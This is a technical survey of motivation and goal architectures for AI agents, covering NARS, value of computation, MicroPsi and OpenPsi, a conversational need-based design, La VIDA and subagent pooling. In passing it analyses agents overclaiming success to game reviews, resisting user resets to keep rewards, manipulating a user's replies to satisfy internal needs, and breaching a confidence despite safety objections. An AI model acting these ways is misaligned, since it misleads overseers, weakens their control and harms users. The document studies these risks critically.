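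Suppose the assistant wants to answer the user's question about sleep and derives the goal of obtaining a certain paper. Then the user finds the answer elsewhere. The original goal is gone, but the derived goal has its own entry, priority and desire value, so the assistant may keep requesting the paper until it succeeds or the goal loses its place. The original goal can also disappear before it is achieved. If 100 other goals outrank it, including the derived goal, trimming removes the original and keeps the derived one. Something similar happens in people, who often want money first as a means and later for its own sake. Psychologists call this functional autonomy.

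Derived goals can also conflict with goals the agent still has. To answer faster, the assistant might derive the goal of closing other programs, while the reference check needs one of them open. NARS can discover the conflict only if it considers the relevant beliefs together in time, and with limited resources it often won't. Its fixed memory size limits how much it can store, but doesn't restrict which goals it ends up with.

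### What a thought is worth

OpenCog and NARS both decide what to think about by comparing numbers attached to pieces of knowledge. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald supplied a standard for judging such numbers, the value of computation. They argued that an agent should choose a thought as it chooses an action, by its expected benefit minus the loss from the time it takes.

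Suppose the assistant can answer from a textbook, which is worth 0.5 to the user for certain, or from a new paper, which is worth 0.9 if its method is sound and 0 if it is flawed. Both are equally likely, so the paper is worth 0.45 on average, and an assistant that doesn't stop to think will use the textbook. Reading the methods section would reveal whether the paper is sound. Half the time the assistant would then switch to the paper and get 0.9, and half the time it would stay with the textbook and get 0.5, for an average of 0.7. If reading costs 0.05, the value of this computation is

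$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0.5\right) - 0.5 - 0.05 = 0.15.$$

Had the textbook been worth 0.95, the same reading would have been a waste of 0.05, because neither result would change the assistant's choice.

A wage for past usefulness need not follow this quantity. Suppose the assistant reads the methods section and finds that the paper is flawed. The reading was useful, so ECAN pays the atoms involved and they stay prominent, but a second reading would gain nothing and lose 0.05. ECAN has paid no wage for a second new paper with the same odds and an unread methods section, although reading that section would again gain 0.2. The second paper will get attention only if importance happens to reach it along a link. Paying for surprise, as in the smoking experiment, has the same weakness, because the news that the paper is flawed is just as surprising when the textbook is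 worth 0.95 and the news makes no difference.

NARS comes closer in one respect, since Isaev's design favours knowledge relevant to current goals and questions. But the methods section is relevant whatever the textbook is worth, so an agent can't use relevance to decide whether to read it either.

In defence of both designs, the exact value of computation is usually impractical to calculate, because the agent would have to spend thought predicting the result of every thought it might have. Past usefulness is easy to record, and it may be a good guide where similar questions keep coming up. Russell and Wefald also used shortcuts, such as valuing each step as if the agent would act straight after it. That shortcut can make an agent stop thinking too early. If reading the methods section takes two steps, with 0.05 deducted for each, and the first reveals nothing on its own, the agent values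 the first step at −0.05, although the two together are worth 0.1.

In *Selecting Computations* (2012), Nicholas Hay, Russell and co-authors treated thinking as a sequence of decisions that ends when the agent acts. They argued that it differs from a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines and each pull pays out. A thought brings no reward by itself, so an agent has no reason to keep examining the option that already looks best unless the result could change its choice. This is directly relevant to OpenCog, because Ikle’ and colleagues proposed choosing each inference step with a bandit method weighted by short-term importance.

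Cognitive scientists apply the same trade-off to people in an approach called resource-rational analysis. According to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), this approach treats limited reasoning as the best performance available under a constraint, and researchers have begun to use it in training language models.

### Language models that decide how long to think

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so its thinking can be measured in tokens and priced. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths trained models with a reward based on a version of the value of computation. The reward was higher the more a chain of reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for the chain's length. Their models produced 20% to 37% fewer tokens with about the same performance. In *AdaptThink* (2025),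 Zhang and colleagues trained models to choose between thinking first and answering immediately. On three sets of mathematics problems, this training cut the average response length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 53% and raised its accuracy by 2.4%.

These methods need correct answers during training. Afterwards, the model has to estimate from the question alone how much thinking will help, and this estimate can be wrong for new types of question. The designer also sets the penalty for each token. If a correct answer is worth 1 and every thousand tokens subtracts 0.02, a model that could raise its chance of being right from 80% to 84% with 3,000 more tokens should stop, because the penalty of 0.06 exceeds the expected gain of 0.04. If the penalty per token were half as large, the model should continue.

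*Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) applies the idea to whole investigations. Its research agent, MIRA, keeps experiments, results and notes in a permanent repository. An outer model reads a selection from this record and either stops or issues a work order with an objective, an approach and criteria for success. An inner model carries out the order. Both models start afresh each time, so decisions about where to direct effort can use past results only if they are in the record.

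### Paying an agent to try harder

Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, a preprint dated November, proposes regulating the effort of a long-lived personal agent much as a firm regulates an employee's. The agent would receive a computing budget, bonuses for verified successes, and more authority as its record improved. Its authority starts with reading files and rises to spending money with the user's approval for each action. Su counts something as a real incentive only if it depends on verified outcomes and changes what the agent can do or what it gets, so a prompt that merely promises a bonus doesn't qualify.

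For each task, a *router* picks the model, thinking depth, memory, authority and level of checking that maximise the expected value of success minus the costs and the risk of an incident. This choice resembles a value-of-computation calculation made outside the agent. The bonuses and promotions are based on past performance, as ECAN's wages are.

Su tested the proposal on real models with 60 tasks in each of four conditions. In two conditions, a small model had one attempt at each task and 1,200 tokens for thinking. In the other two, more valuable tasks went to a larger model with 3,000 tokens, and every task got an external check and, if it failed, a second attempt. In half the conditions, Su also told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success.

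| Condition | Verified success | Relative cost | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, neutral prompt | 90.0% | 0.82 | 6.64 |
| Small model, bonus message | 86.7% | 0.88 | 5.84 |
| Routing and retry, neutral prompt | 100% | 3.96 | 1.62 |
| Routing and retry, bonus message | 100% | 3.71 | 1.52 |

The message had no detectable effect (p = 0.62). Routing and retry helped under the neutral prompt (p = 0.032), but the whole gain came from 15 scheduling tasks, where the success rate rose from 60% to 100%. The small model had already solved every other task. The better results cost 4.8 times as much, assuming the larger model's tokens cost four times as much as the small one's.

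The test changed the model, the thinking budget, the checking and the number of attempts at once, so it can't show what longer thinking contributed. It also assigned resources by the value of the task, regardless of what the agent had done on earlier tasks, so it didn't test the employment-style contract.

Su ran the full contract only in a simulation, where value per unit of cost rose from 7.09 to 16.67. Su programmed the simulated agent to respond to incentives, but even then only some of the backward-looking parts of the contract mattered. Removing the router cut the figure to 3.56. Replacing earned promotions and demotions with a fixed, middling level of authority cut it to 8.66, because the agent was no longer allowed to do the complex tasks that were worth most. But removing the rewards for long service changed the figure by only 0.1%, and moderate changes to the bonus had no clear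 effect.

According to Su, the main risk of metric gaming is that the agent learns to improve its review score instead of its work. In the simulation, the share of claimed successes that were false fell from 33.3% to 11.5%. The real models hardly overclaimed, but they had little opportunity to do so on short tasks with external checks. To counter the risk, Su proposes unpredictable audits and several independent checks, and gives a theorem that the share of false claims cannot exceed the probability that a false claim escapes every check.

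The theorem appears to conflate the share of false claims that pass the audit with the share of passing claims that are false. Suppose an agent succeeds at 10 tasks out of 100 and claims success on all of them. The audit catches half of the 90 false claims and only cancels their payment, so the agent loses nothing by making them. That leaves 45 false claims and 10 true ones, so 82% of the passing claims are false, although the theorem's limit is 50%. Better checks reduce the number of false claims that pass, but their share of all passing claims also depends on how often the agent succeeds.

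Su concedes that even perfect checks would not help if the user's measure of value were wrong, because a more responsive agent would then pursue the wrong thing more effectively. Rewarding an agent for continuing to operate is also risky, because the agent then loses something when the user resets it, and a capable one could learn to prevent resets. Su proposes keeping the agent's early authority low and making resets easy for the user. But the contract also withholds part of the agent's pay until it has served through several reviews, which gives it more to lose from each reset.

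## Needs and modulators: OpenPsi and its conversational version

The bonuses in Su's scheme have no upper limit, so an agent can always use more of them. Needs are different because an agent can satisfy them. Dietrich Dörner, a psychologist at the University of Bamberg, built Psi theory, a general model of the mind, on this idea. *PSI* (2013), a later account of the theory, starts from five basic human needs and treats perception, memory, planning and action as means of satisfying them. Joscha Bach turned the theory into software called MicroPsi. *Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach, 2016) dates the first version to 2003–2007, when it ran agents that explored virtual worlds.

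### How an empty tank changes thinking

Bach, Coutinho and Lichtinger (2019), in *Extending MicroPsi’s Model of Motivation and Emotion for Conversational Agents*, picture a need as a tank that runs dry over time. Eating fills the tank for food, and praise fills the tank for affiliation, the need to belong to a group. An injury or a failure drains a tank. If v is the level of the tank, from 0 to 1, and ω is the importance of the need, the strength of the urge is

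$$\alpha = \omega\,(1 - v)^2.$$

A second quantity, *urgency*, depends on how much time is left to act:

$$\beta = \omega\left(\frac{k - \text{time left}}{k}\right)^2,$$

where k is the length of time before a deadline at which urgency starts to build. Suppose the research assistant has a need for competence with weight 1, the tank is at 0.8, and k is 60 minutes. The urge is only 0.04. But if the user's meeting is six minutes away, the urgency is 0.81, so a weak need with a closing window can still drive the agent to act.

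Urge and urgency both raise arousal, but the *resolution level*, the modulator for depth of thinking, rises with the urge behind the current goal and falls with its urgency. A very hungry agent with all day to find food will therefore plan carefully, while a slightly hungry one with five minutes before the shop closes will rush. MicroPsi stores knowledge as a network through which activation spreads, and the resolution level sets how widely it spreads.

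Another modulator, *focus*, keeps the agent from dithering. An agent that is almost equally hungry and thirsty could walk back and forth between food and water, because each bite makes thirst the stronger urge and each sip makes hunger the stronger one again. Focus raises the threshold that a competing urge has to cross before the agent switches to it.

MicroPsi's design keeps its values bounded, but this doesn't guarantee that disturbances die out. Tank levels stay between 0 and 1, and every modulator has a minimum and a maximum. Totals also have a limit. If that limit is 1, two urges of 0.5 combine to 0.75, because the second adds only half of the remaining 0.5.

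Goals in MicroPsi are events that the agent expects to satisfy or frustrate a need. Satisfying a need produces a pleasure signal and frustrating it produces pain, and the agent learns from these signals which events to seek or avoid. Goals can therefore change while the needs stay the same. An agent's lasting character depends on the parameters of its needs. Bach and colleagues suggest, for example, that a high weight on affiliation and a low weight on competence, with matching sensitivities to loss and gain, would make an agent agreeable.

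This design may allow a shortcut. Some needs respond to events that the agent anticipates, but only while the agent is attending to them. An assistant could therefore slightly ease its need for affiliation by dwelling on praise it expects to receive. Bach and colleagues reduce the effect for events that are uncertain, distant or beyond the agent's skill, which limits the shortcut but doesn't eliminate it.

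To evaluate the model, they annotated videos of human actors with events such as a win, a rejection or a change in expectations, and displayed the resulting needs and modulators in real time. They found the output plausible but said this could not establish the model's psychological accuracy. Because people supplied the annotations, the evaluation also did not test how to recognise events such as a rejection, which a conversational agent has to do for itself.

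### OpenPsi and its phase transitions

*OpenPsi* (Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller, 2011) brought Psi theory into OpenCog, the system whose attention economy the previous section described. In *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2012) formalised part of the theory, borrowed some techniques from MicroPsi, and ran simulations. They report that the agents' emotions emerged from interaction with the environment. They compared how these emotions changed with a psychological theory by Lewis, in which an emotional episode has three phases: trigger, self-amplification and stabilisation. They found "hints of phase transitions" of this kind. In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues used the model to control a virtual robot in a video game.

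"Stabilises" here means that an emotional episode settles down, which is a weaker property than contraction. Under a toy rule where arousal above 0.5 climbs towards 0.9 and arousal below 0.5 sinks towards 0.1, agents starting at 0.51 and 0.49 both settle, but they end up 0.8 apart, whereas a contraction would bring them together. Self-amplification also suggests that the dynamics are not a contraction, because under a contraction with unchanging inputs each step is smaller than the last, while in an amplifying phase the steps grow. If the phases are real and come from the agent's own dynamics, the contraction mapping theorem does not apply to them, and a small event could leave the agent in a lastingly different mood.

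The OpenCog code also mixed two jobs that the theory keeps separate: choosing rules that would achieve a given goal, and modelling how feelings should change the goals. Several developers tried to separate them but did not finish.

### Needs for a conversation

Mikeda and Goertzel's 2026 design cleanly separates these jobs, and its modulators never rewrite goals. The design also replaces hunger and rest with needs that suit a conversation: competence, uncertainty reduction, affiliation, affinity (the quality of being with the user), legitimacy (staying within ethical and safety limits), nurturing and aesthetic coherence.

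Their formula for an urge is

$$u_i = \omega_i\,\phi_i(t_i - n_i),$$

where t is the target, ω the importance weight and φ a nonlinear function. The paper calls n the deficit of the need, but the formula works only if n is its current level. With a target of 0.8, a fall in the level from 0.7 to 0.3 widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.5, and the urge rises as it should. If n were the deficit, a larger deficit would make t − n smaller, and an increasing φ would then lower the urge.

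The formula also pushes in only one direction if φ is an S-shaped function, as Mikeda and Goertzel suggest. They want each need to stay within a band, so that the agent does not try to nurture people without limit. But when nurturing rises above its target, the formula weakens the urge to nurture without creating an urge to stop. Keeping a need within a band would require a second term that applies when the need exceeds its target.

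The design has six modulators, adapted from MicroPsi:

| Modulator | What it controls | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | How positive or negative the agent's outlook is | Pleasure and pain signals from the needs |
| Arousal | Processing speed and readiness to act | Sum of the urges |
| Dominance | Whether the agent approaches or avoids | Expected reward and current competence |
| Resolution level | Detail versus speed | Overall urge minus urgency |
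| Focus | How firmly the agent holds to its current goals | Strength and urgency of the main goal |
| Exteroception | Attention to the user versus reflection | Needs that the outside world can meet, relative to those the agent can meet internally |

A designer can combine these into more familiar settings. For example, "teaching mode" might be a high resolution level with elevated focus and moderate dominance.

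### A distressed student

Mikeda and Goertzel illustrate their ten-stage cycle with CompanionAgent, which guides people through meditation and reflection. When a student opens a session in distress, the agent begins with perception, picking out signs of distress and retrieving the context of recent sessions. In the second stage, it estimates the needs. Suppose every target is 0.8, legitimacy stays on target, and the levels drop to 0.2 for nurturing, 0.4 for affinity and 0.5 for competence. If each urge is the squared gap between target and level, with a weight of 1, the urges for these three needs are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.61.

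In the third stage, these urges set the modulators. Arousal and exteroception are high, the resolution level is raised, and dominance and focus are moderate. The example also gives the agent a "warm" valence, which seems inconsistent with the table, since three needs have just fallen and pain signals should outweigh pleasure. The fourth stage labels this configuration as the feeling of *concern*. In this design, a feeling is a readable summary of the agent's needs and modulators before it acts.

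The agent appraises the situation only in the fifth stage. It tags the message as user distress and as an emotional opening, and marks nurturing, affinity and competence as the needs at stake. Mikeda and Goertzel put modulation before appraisal so that the same message can mean different things to an agent in a different state. But the two are not fully separate, because the agent has to interpret the message to estimate the needs. If the student writes "I'm fine, obviously" and the agent misses the sarcasm during perception, no urge rises, and the agent is already calm when it appraises the message.

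The sixth stage uses memory, stored patterns, logical inference and a language model to generate candidate actions. The candidates are types of action, not yet sentences: Mirror, Empathize, GuideBreath, ClarifyIntensity, StaySilent and SurfaceResource. Because StaySilent is an option, the agent can choose silence for a reason, and a log can record that choice.

The seventh stage scores the candidates on both the fast path (the most pressing need) and the slow path (all the goals). The agent's preference for an action a is a blend of the two:

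$$\pi(a) = \lambda\,\pi_{\text{fast}}(a) + (1 - \lambda)\,\pi_{\text{slow}}(a),$$

$$\lambda = \sigma(\alpha \cdot \text{urgency} + \beta \cdot \text{arousal} - \gamma \cdot \text{resolution need}).$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1. α, β and γ are now coefficients that the designer sets. *Resolution need* is the pressure to think carefully, which rises with ambiguity, uncertainty and risks to legitimacy.

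If all three coefficients are 1, urgency is 0.5, arousal is 0.61 and resolution need is 0.4, then λ is about 0.67. Suppose the fast path gives 0.6 to Empathize and 0.4 to Empathize-then-GuideBreath, while the slow path gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The blend is then 0.47 for Empathize and 0.53 for the combination, which the agent also chooses in the paper. If the student were in an acute crisis, with urgency and arousal at 1 and resolution need at 0.2, λ would be 0.86 and Empathize would score higher, at 0.54 to 0.46.

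When urgency, arousal and resolution need are all zero, the formula gives λ = 0.5 whatever the coefficients, so the fast path keeps half the influence even in a conversation that leaves plenty of time to think. A designer could correct this by subtracting a constant inside σ.

In the eighth stage the agent carries out the action, here by speaking to the student. In the ninth, after the student responds, the agent compares the actual change in each need with the change it expected. Nurturing, affinity and competence have all improved, so the agent labels the result a success it caused, something like relief. Mikeda and Goertzel use the word *emotion* only for this label, which the agent assigns after the action. The label then strengthens the link between Empathize-then-GuideBreath and similar situations. In the tenth stage, MetaMo's outer update limits how far the motivational state can move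 in one cycle.

The learning step depends on the agent's estimate of how the student is doing. A student who writes "thanks, that helped" just to end the session raises the estimate as much as one who feels better, and the agent learns the same thing from both. Because the agent's needs are estimates of this kind, it can satisfy them by changing what the student says.

The same cycle runs in ResearchAgent, with more weight on competence, curiosity and reducing uncertainty. If a user asks for a summary of the literature on sleep and memory, the breadth of the request raises the agent's urge to reduce uncertainty. The slow path then favours asking a clarifying question before any search. Like reading a methods section, discussed in the previous section, asking the question takes little effort and can prevent long, misdirected work.

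### What an objection costs

The slow path gives each action the score

$$\text{Score}(a) = \sum_i w_i \left(\prod_{j=1}^{p_i} C_{ij}(a)\right)^{1/p_i} \prod_k \bigl(1 - D_{ik}(a)\bigr).$$

For each goal i, the agent lists *considerations* C in favour of the action and *discouragements* D against it, all between 0 and 1. It multiplies the geometric mean of the p considerations by one minus each discouragement, then adds up the results across goals, weighting each by its goal's weight w.

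The geometric mean keeps a strong consideration from hiding a weak one, as Mikeda and Goertzel intend. Considerations of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of √0.09 = 0.3. A consideration of 0 makes the whole term for that goal 0.

They also claim that the discouragements give strong objections "veto-like force", especially on legitimacy or safety, but this holds only within a single goal. Suppose CompanionAgent could comfort the student by repeating what another student said in confidence. A discouragement of 1 under legitimacy reduces that goal's term to 0, but the nurturing term is still 0.9. A plain expression of sympathy scores 0.4 on each goal.

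| Action | Legitimacy term | Nurturing term | Score with weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the confidence | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Express sympathy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The agent breaks the confidence despite the strongest objection it can record. In this example, legitimacy would need more than five-ninths of the total weight to prevent this. CompanionAgent actually has eight goals, and if they had equal weights, the strongest possible objection under one goal could lower an action's score by at most an eighth of the maximum.

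The designer could fix this by taking safety objections out of the sum and multiplying the whole score by one minus the discouragement from each, so that a discouragement of 1 makes the score 0. Recording the same objection under every goal would have the same effect. The formula allows this, but Mikeda and Goertzel do not require it.

Even a true veto on the slow path might fail, because its score is blended with the fast path's and carries the least weight when the agent is under the most pressure. In the acute crisis above, λ was 0.86. If the fast path gives breaking the confidence a preference of 0.7 and the slow path gives it 0, the blend is 0.60, and the action wins. As a safeguard, risks to legitimacy raise resolution need, which shifts weight to the slow path. But with resolution need at its maximum of 1 and the coefficients unchanged, the blend is still 0.51. A larger γ would help,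 but it would be safer to remove forbidden actions from the list before either path scores them.

### An architecture without an experiment

Mikeda and Goertzel describe their paper as an "architectural synthesis with partial formalization", not as a validated theory or a complete implementation. They present no experiment, so the student and the literature request illustrate how the design should behave.

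The design has several acknowledged gaps. The set of modulators and the duration of moods aren't settled, and the categories for appraisal are a first attempt. The design specifies what candidate generation should produce more fully than how to do it. Values and legitimacy are "underformalized", which matters a good deal because legitimacy is supposed to stop harmful actions.

They have also not connected the scoring rule to MetaMo's contraction condition. The difficulty appears in near ties. If two copies of the agent score Empathize at 0.451 and 0.449, and both score StaySilent at 0.450, the first speaks and the second stays silent. The student then reacts differently to each, so a difference of 0.002 leads to two different conversations. Smoothing the agent's internal state after each turn does not remove this jump in behavior.

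Their answer to the worry about simulated compliance is to keep records of the agent's states, actions, confidence and limits so that people can audit them. Such records would improve on a bare language model, where nobody can look up which need led to a reply. But a language model also helps propose the actions and may well write the final words. A log entry of "Empathize" shows which action the agent selected, but not whether the sentences that followed were empathetic or manipulative. If a language model also estimates the needs, an auditor would have to check those estimates against the conversation itself.

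### An agent that chooses its own goals

MicroPsi and its descendants start with fixed needs. In *la VIDA*, Ursula Addison (2024) of the City University of New York asks what an agent should do when the goals its owners gave it no longer make sense. She imagines Alfred, a household robot that becomes separated from its family on a sea voyage and ends up on a deserted island with no floors to vacuum. Alfred has to pick new goals that suit its character. The system draws on Julius Kuhl's theory of Personality Systems Interactions, which is also called PSI but is unrelated to Dörner's theory.

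Alfred's character is a numerical profile of five personality traits, ten values (such as achievement at 1.0 and hedonism at −1.0), and needs for autonomy, achievement, power and affiliation. Each possible goal has a similar profile, and the agent ranks goals by how well they fit its character, while also trying to choose useful ones. After pursuing a goal, it records the outcome along with its effort, frustration and well-being, and these records influence later choices. Motivation in La VIDA determines which goals the agent adopts, whereas in OpenPsi it mainly affects how the agent pursues its needs from moment to moment. Changing the character profile in La VIDA can therefore change the agent's purpose.

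Addison compared the system with a baseline that had no motivation component, in 100 runs of up to seven goals each. The motivated agent achieved goals with a higher total utility on average, but the two agents ran in different worlds. The baseline had three assigned goals in the family home, while the motivated agent could choose from six on the island.

| Goal | Utility | Available at home | Available on the island |
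|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 17 | No | Yes |
| Farm | 16 | No | Yes |
| Maintain itself | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| Clean an area | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explore | 6 | No | Yes |
| Recharge | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The average utility is 9 for the goals at home and 11 for those on the island. An agent that picked goals at random and always succeeded would therefore score 22% higher on the island without any motivation. To isolate the effect of the motivation system, Addison would have to run both agents on the island with the same six goals.

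Addison calls the results "far from conclusive" and notes that they may depend on the starting values, such as the goal utilities. The abstract of the journal version (Addison, 2025, in *La VIDA*) again suggests that motivation leads to more useful goals. Addison (2026), also in *La VIDA*, reprints that abstract. "Useful" has a narrow meaning here, because the utilities were random numbers, generated once and then reused. Cooking has the highest utility, for example, even though Alfred is alone on an island with nobody to feed.

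## Agents made of subagents: two formal models

The Psi designs give each agent a single set of needs, and La VIDA gives it a single character. An agent can also be a group of subagents, like those that bid against one another in the Hayek machine. Two recent theories model such groups without bidding. One concerns whether every member can be better off inside the group than alone, and the other concerns how the group's average goal changes when some members' goals bring greater rewards than others.

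### Pooling subagents

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent that gives an outcome a high probability both expects and favours it, and its utility from outcome o is log P(o). The link between expecting and favouring comes from active inference, a theory on which agents act to bring about what they predict. The logarithm comes from the training of language models, which rewards a model for the log-probability it gives to the training text. Treating predictions as preferences is a strong assumption, since a language model's 90% probability for a sad ending does not show that the model favours one.

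There are two standard ways to combine the distributions of several subagents:

$$P_{\text{lin}}(o) = \sum_i \beta_i P_i(o), \qquad P_{\text{log}}(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}.$$

The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the product so that the probabilities also add up to 1. The *linear pool* is an average, equivalent to choosing one subagent at random, in proportion to its weight, and letting it decide. The *logarithmic pool* is a geometric mean, so a very low probability from one subagent lowers the result sharply, and a zero from any subagent with positive weight is a veto. CompanionAgent's scoring rule has no such veto. The logarithmic pool also suits neural networks, because a network that adds up scores from several components and then converts the total into probabilities is pooling logarithmically.

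Suppose the research assistant consists of two subagents, Check and Tidy, with equal weights. Both mostly want to answer the user's question, but Check's second choice is to check references and Tidy's is to tidy the notes.

| Outcome | Check | Tidy | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.934 |
| Check references | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.033 |
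| Tidy notes | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.033 |

Lee and colleagues measure what a subagent gains from membership by its *welfare gap*,

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_P[\log P_i] - \mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\log P_i].$$

The first term is the subagent's average utility when the pool P chooses the outcome, and the second is its average utility when it chooses alone. A group has *strict unanimity* if the gap is positive for every member.

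With natural logarithms, Check's average utility is −0.380 alone, −0.338 under the logarithmic pool (a gain of 0.042) and −0.484 under the linear pool (a loss of 0.104). Tidy's figures are the same by symmetry, so this group has strict unanimity only under the logarithmic pool.

### Why two outcomes are not enough

Both subagents gain because the logarithmic pool gives their shared favourite, answering the question, a higher probability than either gives it alone. Each subagent's second choice loses probability because the other subagent gives it a low one, and most of the lost probability goes to the shared favourite. The rest goes to the outcome each subagent likes least, which rises from 0.01 to 0.033, but the gain on the shared favourite outweighs this loss.

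With two outcomes this cannot happen. If subagent i gives the first outcome probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the welfare gap simplifies to

$$\Delta_i = (x - x_i)\log\frac{x_i}{1 - x_i},$$

and x always lies strictly between the two members' probabilities. Suppose one subagent gives answering 0.9, the other gives it 0.6, and the only alternative is tidying. The equal-weight pool gives it 0.786. This is an improvement for the second subagent, which gains 0.075, but the first loses 0.25. If the two preferred different outcomes, both would lose. Two subagents with different distributions over two outcomes therefore cannot both gain, whatever their weights.

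Linear pooling fails for any number of outcomes. Averaging different distributions always produces one with more entropy, or randomness, than the members' distributions have on average. The weighted sum of the welfare gaps is therefore negative, so at least one member loses welfare.

Lee and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can achieve strict unanimity for a group of any size. Their construction, like the example, gives all members the same favourite and each member a different second choice. They also prove that for some sets of subagents, no choice of positive weights makes every member better off.

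The baseline for measuring gains from cooperation is a subagent acting alone, which draws an outcome at random from its own distribution. By its own measure, the subagent would do better to always choose its favourite outcome. If Check did this, its utility would be −0.117, far better than under either pool, and it would need no partner. Some of the measured gain from cooperation therefore comes from acting less randomly.

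### Copying, splitting and small changes

Lee and colleagues want the theory to work even when subagents have subagents of their own. If a designer replaces a subagent with several that pool to the same distribution and split its weight, the overall pool does not change. If the replacements are exact copies, each has the same welfare gap as the original, a result they call cloning invariance.

When the replacements differ, some can lose even if every member of the original group gains. For example, Check could be the equal pool of two parts, one that assigns 99.9% to answering the question and one that assigns 83% to checking references. The assistant's behaviour stays the same after the split, and Check as a whole still gains from membership, but the second part is much worse off than it would be alone.

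The continuity result covers small changes to a subagent. If the pool stays fixed and a subagent gains from it, a subagent with a sufficiently similar distribution gains too. Openness is the corresponding result for the whole agent. If pooling some group of subagents with strict unanimity produces the agent's distribution, every sufficiently similar distribution can be produced this way too. The proof adjusts the subagents to fit the new distribution, so it does not guarantee that the original subagents would still gain. It also does not show that the agent would return to its earlier state after a change.

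Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of distinct subagents. The existence of such a decomposition is therefore no evidence that a network contains those subagents, and these results do not help a researcher find subagents in a real network. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the subagents need not correspond to circuits or personas in a trained model.

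Lee and colleagues' one application to training concerns the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a model to be helpful can make the opposite behaviour easier to elicit. Suppose training gives more weight to a benevolent persona while a constraint keeps the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged. To cancel the added influence, either another benevolent persona must lose weight or an opposed one must gain it. This conclusion depends on the constraint being tight, since a model that is free to become more benevolent doesn't need to cancel that influence. They also prove that, for the same small amount of overall change, bringing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than only reinforcing the benevolent one. Both results are approximations for small changes.

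The International Conference on Machine Learning published the paper in 2026. Its model describes a single moment, so it includes no successor and no actions that change the subagents. It also treats the weights as fixed, although an agent that can rewrite itself could change them. In the example, both subagents gain from an equal split, but each has a reason to change it because each would do best with about two-thirds of the weight. If Check had that share, Tidy would be slightly worse off than if it acted alone.

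### Ngo's case for coalitions

Richard Ngo, one of the paper's three authors, has argued informally that a coalition of cooperating subagents is a better basic picture of an agent than a maximiser of expected utility. The usual way to merge two maximisers is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. If two flatmates merge this way with equal weights, and each values cake in proportion to the amount they receive, the merged agent will give all the cake to whichever flatmate is slightly easier to supply. Ngo thinks that arrangements like this break down as soon as the bargaining is less than ideal. He sees these failures as signs that the theory is missing something, while a defender of maximisers would treat them as messy details.

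He also argues that an agent needs subagents to cope robustly with hard domains, where it has to invent new concepts. He wants a *scale-free* theory that describes a person's drives, the person and a group of people in the same terms. *Hierarchical Agency* similarly requires wholes and parts to be the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. The logarithmic pool does, because pooling distributions produces another distribution, which can join a larger pool.

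Critics reply that the flatmates may have no reason to complain. If neither knows in advance who will be easier to supply with cake, each can expect more cake on average from the merged agent than from a guaranteed equal split.

A more technical objection is that a coalition that cares about fairness is unstable. Such a coalition may prefer tossing a coin for an indivisible prize to giving it outright to either member, even if it doesn't mind which of them gets it. This preference violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Critics argue that the members could pick a leader at random and obey it, and the group would then be an ordinary maximiser. Ngo answers that a random leader loses most of the benefit of compromise. He grants that coalitions can collapse, as countries fall into dictatorship, but expects those that collapse to lose out to those that don't.

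The pooling results give this answer some support. Linear pooling amounts to choosing a leader at random, and it left Check and Tidy 0.146 worse off than logarithmic pooling did. But this comparison uses log-probability to measure welfare, and a critic could reject that measure.

Other objections are compatible with the coalition picture but cast doubt on how much it explains. A theory of what ant colonies and countries have in common may not explain how millions of people cooperate on a space programme. The argument from robustness is also incomplete, because an agent with a single goal can keep many competing hypotheses and concepts. A need for variety therefore does not show that its parts must have different goals.

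### When some goals pay better

Even a coalition in which everyone gains can change its overall goal if its members' resources grow at different rates. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, models this for fleets of agents, and the same equations apply to subagents inside one agent. Qian starts from the premise that evidence can correct a false belief, but no fact about the world determines what an agent ought to value. In the model, goals therefore change only when a controller pulls them towards a target or when members whose goals yield high returns acquire more resources.

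Let member a have a goal kₐ and a share wₐ of the resources, and let the fleet's average goal be the share-weighted mean of the goals. Control moves each goal towards the target k* at rate γ:

$$\dot{k}_a = -\gamma(k_a - k^*).$$

The dot means "rate of change". Selection moves the shares according to how fast each member's resources grow, Gₐ, compared with the average:

$$\dot{w}_a = w_a(G_a - \bar{G}).$$

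The average goal changes through both routes:

$$\dot{\bar{k}} = \sum_a w_a\dot{k}_a + \sum_a \dot{w}_a k_a = -\gamma(\bar{k} - k^*) + \sum_a w_a(G_a - \bar{G})k_a.$$

The last sum is the covariance between the members' goals and their growth. Qian approximates growth as a straight line in the goal, with slope g, so that Gₐ exceeds the average by g times the amount by which kₐ does. The covariance is then V times g, where V is the variance of the goals, and the drift equation becomes

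$$\dot{\bar{k}} = -\gamma(\bar{k} - k^*) + Vg.$$

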